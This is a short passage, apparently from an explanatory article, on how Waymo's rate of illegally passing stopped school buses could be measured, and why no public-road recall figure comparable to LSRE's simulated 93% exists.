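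Waymo could calculate the rate from its own logs. For each city and software release, it would need the number of times a car met a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out, how many times the car passed illegally, and how often it consulted a remote worker. Someone outside the company would have to check the number of encounters against camera footage from the buses, because a car that fails to recognise a stopped bus may not log the encounter, and these misses matter most for a classifier. The public records contain no figure comparable to LSRE's 93% recall on the simulated school-bus variant, because calculating recall requires a complete list of unsafe frames. The simulator experiment started from such a list, but none exists for public roads.
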